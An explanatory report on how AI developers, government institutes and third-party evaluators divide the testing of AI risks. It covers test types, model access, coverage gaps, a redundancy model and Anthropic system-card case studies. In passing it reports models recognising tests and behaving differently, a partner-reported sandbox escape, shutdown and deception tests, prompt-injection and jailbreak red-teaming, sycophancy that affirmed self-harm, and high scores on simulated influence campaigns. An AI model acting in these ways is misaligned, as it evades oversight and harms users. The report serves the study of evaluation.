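# How AI developers, government institutes and third-party evaluators divide the testing of AI risks

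## Who tests advanced AI models, and for which risks

Advanced AI models are general-purpose systems that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Government institutes, independent organizations and the companies that build the models all test them for dangerous abilities and behavior. The results affect what reaches the public. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

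An evaluator is any organization that tests a model for risk, including the model's own developer. A risk domain is a class of harm, such as cyberattacks, that evaluators test as a unit. Most outside testing is voluntary, and evaluators largely choose which domains to test.

### What a test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful when asked, with no safeguards to stop it. The tester starts from a threat, such as a novice who wants to grow a virus, identifies the steps where that person would need help, and turns those steps into tasks. The model attempts them, often with software tools and several tries, and the tester compares its score with that of human experts or with a threshold the developer set beforehand. Where possible, the tester uses a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, since refusals hide what the model can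 do. An uplift study goes further by comparing how people perform the same task with and without the AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such studies as particularly relevant to malicious use.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance). A poorly designed test can miss an ability that the model has, and even a careful test may leave evaluators to make a judgment call. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models.

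A test of behavior, or propensity, measures what a model tends to do when it could do something else. A tester might put the model to work in a simulated company, let it find out that its operators plan to replace it, and see whether it deceives them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers benchmarks for milder traits, such as risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond the model's competence, and shows that differences in these traits predict differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities.

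A particular weakness of behavior tests is that a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavior audit, Anthropic's scoring linked the model's awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticized Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

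A safeguard test measures whether a model's refusals, filters and monitoring hold up when a tester tries to get past them, an exercise called red-teaming. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrate how this differs from a capability test. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations in those fields must apply for Mythos. A capability test on Mythos therefore shows what the model can do, and a safeguard test on Fable shows whether an ordinary user can access those capabilities. Safeguards often fail. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore Consensus, cite a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 commercial systems.

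All of these tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out, because a model may be able to do worse than anything testers observe. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025, which missed how strongly the model flattered users. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behavior, including self-harm.

### The risk domains

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the developer tested and safeguarded it. System cards are the main public record of who tested what, but they are uneven. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, compares how transparent and verifiable several companies' cards are.

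The same domains recur in system cards and in researchers' lists. In plain terms, the most common tests look like this:

- For biological and chemical weapons, the tester asks the model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.
- For radiological and nuclear weapons, which complete the group that the field abbreviates as CBRN, the tester checks whether the model knows things about weapons material that ordinary textbooks leave out.
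- For cyberattacks, the model gets a simulated company network and has to break in.
- For loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, the tester orders a shutdown and sees whether the model interferes.
- For automated AI research, the model attempts the work of a developer's own engineers, such as speeding up the training of another model.
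- For manipulation, people talk with the model about a political question, and the tester measures whether their opinions move.

For example, the recent card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats, autonomy, cyber capabilities, alignment, safeguards, influence campaigns, and attacks that hijack an AI agent through hidden instructions, according to a section-by-section review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

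*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks differently, into intentional misuse, unintended behavior of the system, information security and "emergent social phenomena". The last category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which is missing from the list above. How finely a list divides each domain also matters. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model had improved at identifying software vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single entry for "cyberattacks" would hide that difference, and it would not show whether an evaluator had tested both skills or only one.

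### How the field formed

The British and US governments announced the first state institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More countries followed, and in 2024 the institutes formed an international network, which has ten members. Names changed along with political priorities. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more attention to the potential of commercial AI, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In May 2026 the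 US center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements build on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By October 2026 the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

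### What each kind of evaluator has

Developers have far more access to their models than any outside tester. They can test a model while it is still in training, examine its internals, remove its safeguards, and use as much computing power on the tests as they choose. But they also have a product to release, which Brundage and colleagues describe as a structural conflict of interest. A company may press its safety team to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe groupthink, in which people who work closely together stop voicing doubts.

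Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge. According to a May 2026 article, *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the US center's testing group draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among other agencies. Staff there know how real weapons programs and intrusions work. Governments can also set minimum requirements for testers and penalize negligent ones. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the UK institute and the US center found safety problems that developers then fixed. In the same paper, they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the testing.

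A government institute is independent of the developer but not of the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials of the US center to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

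Third-party evaluators offer specialist skill and independence from both developers and government. An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them and apply lessons from one to another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) makes third-party evaluation part of a "trust but verify" approach and recommends legal protection for those who do it. But evaluators' independence is limited. Brundage and colleagues point out that they rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation to run its next test has a reason to avoid offending that company.

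### Access

A developer or government decides what an outside evaluator can test and when. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about it, and time for testing.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internals. Evaluators with deeper access miss fewer dangerous abilities, but deeper access also raises the risk that trade secrets leak, which is the main reason developers are cautious about granting it. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December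 2025, most evaluators had only the same public access as ordinary users, and only a few got early or privileged access.

The information that developers give evaluators covers matters such as the training data, the safeguards and the developers' own results. It can be very limited. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR, a third-party evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

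Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues judge that with three weeks or less, an evaluator usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. A short window therefore probably affects which domains evaluators test as well as how well they test them, because an evaluator in a hurry will run whatever tests it already has.

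Evaluators who wait for a model's public release do not need the developer's permission to test it, but the product's guardrails obscure what the underlying model can do, usage limits keep samples small, and any harm may already be under way. The first two problems do not apply to models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. The US center assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. Governments also withhold information that some tests require. For example, an evaluator without security clearance cannot check a model's answer about nuclear weapon design against the classified facts.

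### Coverage, duplication and gaps

A coverage table shows which evaluators have published tests for each risk domain. The table below is an invented example for one developer's models. Its last column contains information that readers could not get from published tests alone.

| Risk domain | Developer | Government institute | Third-party evaluator | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Virology questions, March | Similar virology questions, March | None | Institute, by mandate |
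| Cyberattacks | Simulated network, March | None | Reran the developer's test in April to check the score | Developer, by its own safety policy |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Nothing published | None | Institute, by mandate |
| Emotional dependence | None | None | One study, two years ago | Nobody |

The biological weapons row shows duplication, where two evaluators tested the same domain in much the same way and neither planned to check the other. The cyberattack row shows replication, where a second test was run deliberately to check the first. The tests themselves may look identical in both cases, so the difference is whether the second was planned as a check. Two entries in the same row can also be neither. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published five of its own cyber capability tests alongside the UK institute's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. Both sets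 fall under cyberattacks, but they may well measure different things.

Emotional dependence is a coverage gap, a risk domain that no evaluator has in its mandate or tests regularly. The table has an entry in that row because someone tested the domain once. Because nobody is responsible for testing it, no evaluator has to give a reason if the next model isn't tested.

An institute can also be responsible for testing a risk without any public sign of a test. In the invented table's nuclear row, the institute may have run a classified test, or none. The US center shows how this can happen in practice. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead on unclassified tests of national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, and by November 2026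 it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anyone who filled in a coverage table from public documents that month could have left the center's recent cells empty for risks it is clearly responsible for testing.

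## When a second test of one risk is worth more than a first test of another

An evaluator with the staff and computing time for one more test can choose a risk that others already test or one that nobody tests. The first test of a risk usually finds more than a repeat does. But a second test of a severe risk is sometimes more useful than a first test of a milder one, because every test misses things and some risks are much worse than others.

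### The case for dividing the domains

Specialists in testing are scarce, and a virologist can't help much with a test of network intrusion. Shortly before the government institutes' network first met in November 2024, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that members could save time, staff and money by agreeing on roles and not duplicating research. *Safer together*, an article from the same period on the OECD's AI policy site, went further and suggested that each institute could specialize in a theme and the others could recognize its results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every member country.

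Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, governments already accept chemical safety data from each other's laboratories. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves more than EUR 309 million a year, and names this system as a major source of those savings. AI evaluators do not yet have such a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the field has no technical standards for tests of dangerous capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

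Specialization also makes institutes dependent on each other. *Safer together* warns that a political shift or a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation, and an institute that had relied on its partner to test a critical domain would then have no test of it.

### The chance that every tester misses a hazard

Suppose that a model has a hazard, meaning a dangerous ability or behavior, in a domain that n evaluators test. One success is enough to expose it. With probability c, the hazard is of a kind that the testers' shared methods cannot find, however many people apply them. Otherwise it is findable, and each tester misses it with probability m, independently of the others. All n testers then miss a findable hazard with probability mⁿ, which gives the overall chance P that nobody finds the hazard:

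P = c + (1 − c)mⁿ

The table uses c = 0.1 and m = 0.3. These values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of AI testing.

| Testers in the domain | Chance that all miss the hazard | Reduction due to the last tester added | How many times as much the domain must matter to justify that tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.189 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 11 |
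| 4 | 0.107 | 0.017 | 37 |

The last column compares each tester with the first tester in an untested domain, who removes 0.63. A domain's importance is the chance that the model has a hazard there, multiplied by the harm if everyone misses it. A third tester removes only about 0.057, so adding one is the better choice only if the domain that already has two testers is at least about eleven times as important as the untested one.

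The value of c does not affect that figure, as long as it is the same in both domains. A first tester removes (1 − c)(1 − m) and a third removes (1 − c)(1 − m)m², so c cancels out and the ratio is 1/m². With c = 0.4, for example, both testers remove less (0.42 and 0.038), but the ratio is still eleven. However many testers there are, the chance that they all miss the hazard cannot fall below c. At c = 0.4, three testers all miss it 42% of the time, and a hundred would all miss it 40% of the time.

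The ratio does change if the two domains have different blind spots. If c is 0.4 in the crowded domain and 0.1 in the empty one, the crowded domain has to matter 17 times as much. If the values are reversed, because the empty domain has the immature methods, the figure is about seven.

The reliability of each tester has a much larger effect. If testers miss half of the findable hazards, adding a third tester to one domain is worth more than a first test of another once the first domain matters four times as much. If they miss only a tenth, it has to matter a hundred times as much. Repeat tests are therefore most useful where single tests are unreliable, which probably includes tests limited to the one-week windows that Charnock and colleagues describe.

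A tester with different methods can also find hazards inside the blind spot. Suppose the third tester finds half of these hazards and is as good as the others at everything else. With c = 0.1, this tester removes 0.107, nearly twice as much as one who uses the shared methods, and the threshold falls from eleven to about six. With c = 0.4 in both domains, the threshold falls below two. A large shared blind spot is thus a reason to add a tester with different methods rather than another with the same ones.

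Spare testers also protect against dropouts. If each tester has a 20% chance of dropping out, the chance that a given tester misses a findable hazard rises from 0.3 to 0.44, and the threshold for a third tester falls to about five.

All of this assumes that testers work just as hard when others are testing the same risk. Scott Sagan questioned the same assumption about guards at nuclear facilities in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which argues that more guards may produce less security. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on assuming a fixed drop for each added guard. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level,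 the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective and stays there well past a dozen guards. Bunn found no public data that would show which model is right.

In the worked example, adding a third AI tester would make things worse if everyone relaxed enough for m to rise from 0.3 to more than about 0.45. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure how well guards perform. The equivalent for AI would be to plant known flaws in a model and record which evaluators find them. The results would also give rough estimates of m and c.

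### How much testers' errors overlap

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the problem behind c, which they call common-cause failure. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) splits a component's chance of failure into an independent part and a dependent part. The dependent part requires a "coupling factor", such as a shared design or maintenance procedure, that lets one cause affect several components. AI evaluators could be coupled by a shared benchmark, threat model or access restriction.

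In the best-known experiment on such coupling, in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. On 429 of a million random inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In AI testing, the closest thing to a specification is the threat model, and two evaluators who start from the same one may well leave out the same step.

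Yet the repetition still helped when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. At the same level of overlap, AI testers should gain more from repetition than these trios did, because only one tester has to find a hazard, whereas at least two of the three programs had to be correct.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) expresses the loss by dividing the gain from redundancy by the gain that independent failures would have produced. In the worked example, someone who knew only that one tester misses 37% of hazards and assumed independence would expect two testers to miss 14%. They actually miss 18%, so the second delivers about 81% of the expected gain.

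Evaluators' tests can also overlap when they use language models to grade answers, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared the errors of ten such judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, at which ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right much more often, but their errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.56.

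It is unclear how much switching to another developer's model helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors overlapped about as much across companies as within one. Combining leading models with weaker open-weight ones roughly doubled the amount of independent information, but on one of the two datasets the three leading models voting alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed group. Switching to another type of grader may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated across two kinds of AI judge.

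Sometimes two tests overlap completely. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue that both imported the same table of constants, so their status codes for a satellite could never differ. Someone found the errors by checking the source's documentation. Two evaluators who use the same benchmark have the same problem if its answer key is wrong.

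### Which kinds of outside assessment repeat work

The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. They call for different amounts of repetition.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Only one form of it, replication, involves running the tests again. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, questions about pathogens might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model.

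For robustness, outsiders test the developer's safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break through the safeguards, so the same domain gets a different test. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, so it is closer to a division of labor.

In the formula, replication lowers m. It can expose faulty code, biased scoring, or a result that changes when someone rewords the prompt. It does little to reduce c, because it reuses the same questions and so has the same blind spot. A robustness assessment can reduce c, and so can a methodology review, even though the reviewer never runs the model. In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research similarly distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. A dangerous-capability test generates facts, for example, while METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was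 analysis. Shlegeris thinks the two need different skills and objects that widely cited papers, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, conflate them. The distinction matters for a coverage table because a review of someone else's test could easily be mistaken for a second test.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends replicating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a score just below the danger level for autonomous AI research. This fits the formula because a small mistake is most likely to change the verdict in a close case. Replication also takes considerable time and computing power, and the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test. The results may still differ because models do not respond the same way every time. For models far from any threshold, the Forum considers targeted confirmation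 sufficient. However, the Forum represents developers, and its report largely leaves them to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

### Matching domains to government and private evaluators

The formula treats all testers as interchangeable, but only some tests need a government. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule for which ones do in nine existing auditing regimes, nearly all American, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked who did each part. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

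From these cases they derive a procedure in three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk is poorly understood, the developer's claims are costly to verify, or the information is sensitive. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Private auditors become more attractive as the number of audits grows.
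3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. A private market under public oversight could handle black-box tests and most audits of a company's governance and security. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US would need hundreds of public staff for this. They acknowledge that their nine cases show who audits each industry, but not whether the arrangement works.

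*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adapts this framework to decide who should design the tests. An institute can design a test alone or with contractors, a funder can pay a third party to design it, or the AI company can design it. The memo mentions nine criteria for choosing between these options but lists eight under numbered headings.

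| Depends on | Criterion | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Expertise in the risk | Whoever has it or can build it in time |
| Risk domain | Sensitive or classified information | Government |
| Risk domain | Urgency | Whoever can finish first |
| Risk domain | Incentive to prevent the harm | Government, if private evaluators have conflicts of interest |
| Method | Access to the model | The developer, or outsiders with special access |
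| Method | Cost | Whoever can pay for experts, data and computing power |
| Method | Skill with the method | Often developers or private specialists |
| Method | Ease of checking the finished test | Private evaluators, if a public body can tell whether the test works |

Decision-makers first use the criteria to identify who can design a test, then look among those candidates for whoever is fast and sufficiently independent. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, decision-makers ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

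Government is well suited to testing whether models give detailed help with advanced biological weapons. A thorough test may need classified information and deep access to the model, which rules out most private evaluators at the first stage. The possible harm to the public is enormous, so independence matters more than speed. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should design these tests in-house. The three steps of Stein and colleagues lead to the same conclusion, and since only a few companies build such models, a public body might be able to keep up with the testing.

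Black-box tests of cyber misuse suit private evaluators better because there is plenty of expertise outside government, most of the information is unclassified, and the tests need no special access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that institutes fund several third parties, and perhaps require AI companies to design some tests that others can verify. Funding several third parties builds in repetition, and they list replication among the advantages of grants.

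The two frameworks are not fully compatible here. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardized. Thurnherr and colleagues rate cyber misuse as highly uncertain and poorly standardized. So under both frameworks, private testers can test for cyber misuse, but a public body should choose or pay them. Getting access to models has also become harder since the memo appeared in January 2025, because an ordinary account does not include models such as Mythos 5.2.

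Different kinds of evaluators can also share the testing within one domain. Thurnherr and colleagues again recommend funding several third parties for uplift studies of whether a model helps people use public information to build biological weapons.

### Why evaluators crowd together, and when they should

Evaluators who choose which risks to test have little reason to follow the formula. Someone who finds that a model can help make a pathogen will probably get more attention than someone who tests a model's effect on lonely users. Scientists face similar incentives. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarizes a model by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren of why some research communities emphasize highly technical problems so heavily. In the model, a community may have to over-reward its central problems to make sure somebody solves them.

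Money can have the same effect. Stein and colleagues expect public bodies to build expertise in risks that already have the public's attention. Third-party evaluators depend on AI companies, as Thurnherr and colleagues also note, and this can give them a reason to offer the tests that companies want to buy. Even a list of expected tests that a government publishes to help may discourage evaluators from trying anything else.

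Existing tests also attract more testing. An evaluator can run a published virology benchmark without designing anything, while testing a new domain requires a threat model, new questions and experts to check them. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable pattern in genetics. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. In a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, showing participants the value of one attractive project led to fewer breakthroughs because more of them relied on others to explore. Competition weakened this effect but did not remove it. This evidence comes from outside AI testing, so it makes crowding among AI evaluators plausible but does not show that crowding caused the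 gaps researchers have measured.

Crowding can also be the right choice. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) notes that society can benefit when many researchers race to solve a problem with a large social impact. In AI testing, the benefit is a smaller chance of missing a catastrophe. A fourth tester with the same methods is worth adding if a risk matters more than 37 times as much as the best empty domain, so it would be worth adding one for biological weapons if they matter 50 times as much.

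A fifth tester using the same method is not worth more than a first tester in the empty domain, because the threshold rises to 123. By then, nearly all of the remaining risk is in the blind spot, where more of the same testing has no effect. A fifth tester with a new method that could find half of the hazards in the blind spot would still do more than four times as much good as that first tester. The argument from catastrophe therefore justifies having many evaluators in biology if they use different methods, rather than all running the same virology questions.

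The figure of 50 is also a guess, and it is least reliable for domains that nobody has tested. A cheap first test of such a domain gives evidence of how much the domain matters, and the formula omits this benefit. The threshold for adding a third tester should therefore be somewhat higher than eleven to one.

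## How developers choose what outsiders test

Before releasing a model, the developer decides which risks to test itself, which outside evaluators to invite and what those evaluators may see. No authority assigns risk domains to evaluators, so a few companies allocate most of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*; Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Such testing is voluntary, so the institute could not require it. By November the institute was included again, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on its tests, according to Mowshowitz's review.

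### From the developer's policy to the published result

Developers start with their own safety policies when choosing what outsiders test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A second document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, adds thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Many of the company's other tests, such as those on child safety and elections, come from its rules for users.

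Anthropic also decides when to stop testing something. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, the company did not run its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire a test of whether a model can design virus DNA that gets past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, since a high score may not mean that the DNA would work. Once it has safeguards against a risk, it may spend less time assessing whether a new model has crossed the threshold for that risk.

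Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in that card. The Frontier Model Forum considers outsiders particularly valuable when a model is near a danger threshold, or when the subject is highly specialized or classified.

Outside testers do different jobs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped create all the automated tests on known biological weapons in the September card, but Anthropic chose the model version and interpreted the scores. METR ran tasks it chose itself. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked under contract and tried to break through the cyber safeguards.

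Developers' contracts with outside testers vary. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The scope may leave out the question that matters most for the release. For example, METR gathered evidence on how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, but noted that it had not set out to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so that judgment stayed with Anthropic.

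The developer also picks the version of the model that outsiders test. The UK institute first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it published results for a newer one. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. It completed a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post on LessWrong, calls the gap between the two versions substantial, and anyone who relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer one.

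Safeguards can also change between an outside test and release. The UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the result.

Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking filters on. When a filter flags a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. As a result, a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads, mostly tested Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and that 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. The test still gives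 customers some idea of what to expect from the product. In the biology exercises, by contrast, participants generally used an earlier version of Fable 5.1 without safeguards.

METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the time the European code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. It ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1.

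The last step is publication, which may need the developer's approval. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said no other report on its website had needed such approval. Outside partners can also restrict what a developer publishes. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the September card with internal discussions. Its review included two observations that the card did not describe individually. Anthropic responded that these came from external partners and that it would need their approval to say more.

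Developers can revise system cards after publishing them. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and two days later it added a credit for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had contributed to a virology test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and six days later it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model and said more about their limitations.

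### Who tested which risks

The table is based on Anthropic's September card, and its last column adds outside tests of other 2026 models. The entries for GPT-6 Astra come from Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, which names the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research as outside testers. "None listed" means Anthropic's card has no section on outside tests of that domain. A dash means the table has no example, though someone may have run a test.

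| Risk domain | Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Outside testers of the same model | Outside testers of other 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Frontier Design Group (planning exercise); unnamed experts | – |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No separate test listed | None listed | – |
| Cyberattack skills | Yes | None listed | UK institute (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5) |
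| Safeguards against cyber misuse | Yes | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | UK institute (GPT-5.5) |
| Automated AI research | Yes | METR | METR (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
| Loss of control and deception | Yes | Unnamed partner (reported a sandbox escape) | UK institute (Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Astra); Apollo Research (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Hijacking of agents by hidden instructions | Yes | Gray Swan | Gray Swan (Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8) |
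| Influence campaigns | Yes | None listed | – |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Yes | None listed | – |
| Child safety | Yes | None listed | – |
| Elections and political bias | Yes | None listed | – |

Cyber safeguards had the most named outside testers. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests and 10a Labs more than 6,700, while Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and ran an automated attacker on them. None of the three got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

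Anthropic named no outside tester for influence campaigns, although its own result was unsettling. The company asked a version of the model without safeguards to run campaigns on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming social divisions, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the test's maximum, and another AI model simulated the targets, so the test could not show whether real people would have changed their minds. An outside study with human participants could have helped answer that.

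Using the illustrative numbers from the previous section, adding a third tester with new methods to one domain is worth more than adding a first outside tester to another only if the more heavily tested domain matters about six times as much. Cyber safeguards may well matter that much, but Anthropic does not make this comparison in the card.

The nuclear row may omit a classified test, and other rows may omit unpublished ones. Anthropic could not describe two of the outside testers' observations, so cards do not always report outside findings in full.

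The developers share some evaluators. The UK institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and so did METR, if its 2025 work on GPT-5 counts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organizations can do this work well. A gap in METR's methods, for example, could affect the testing of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

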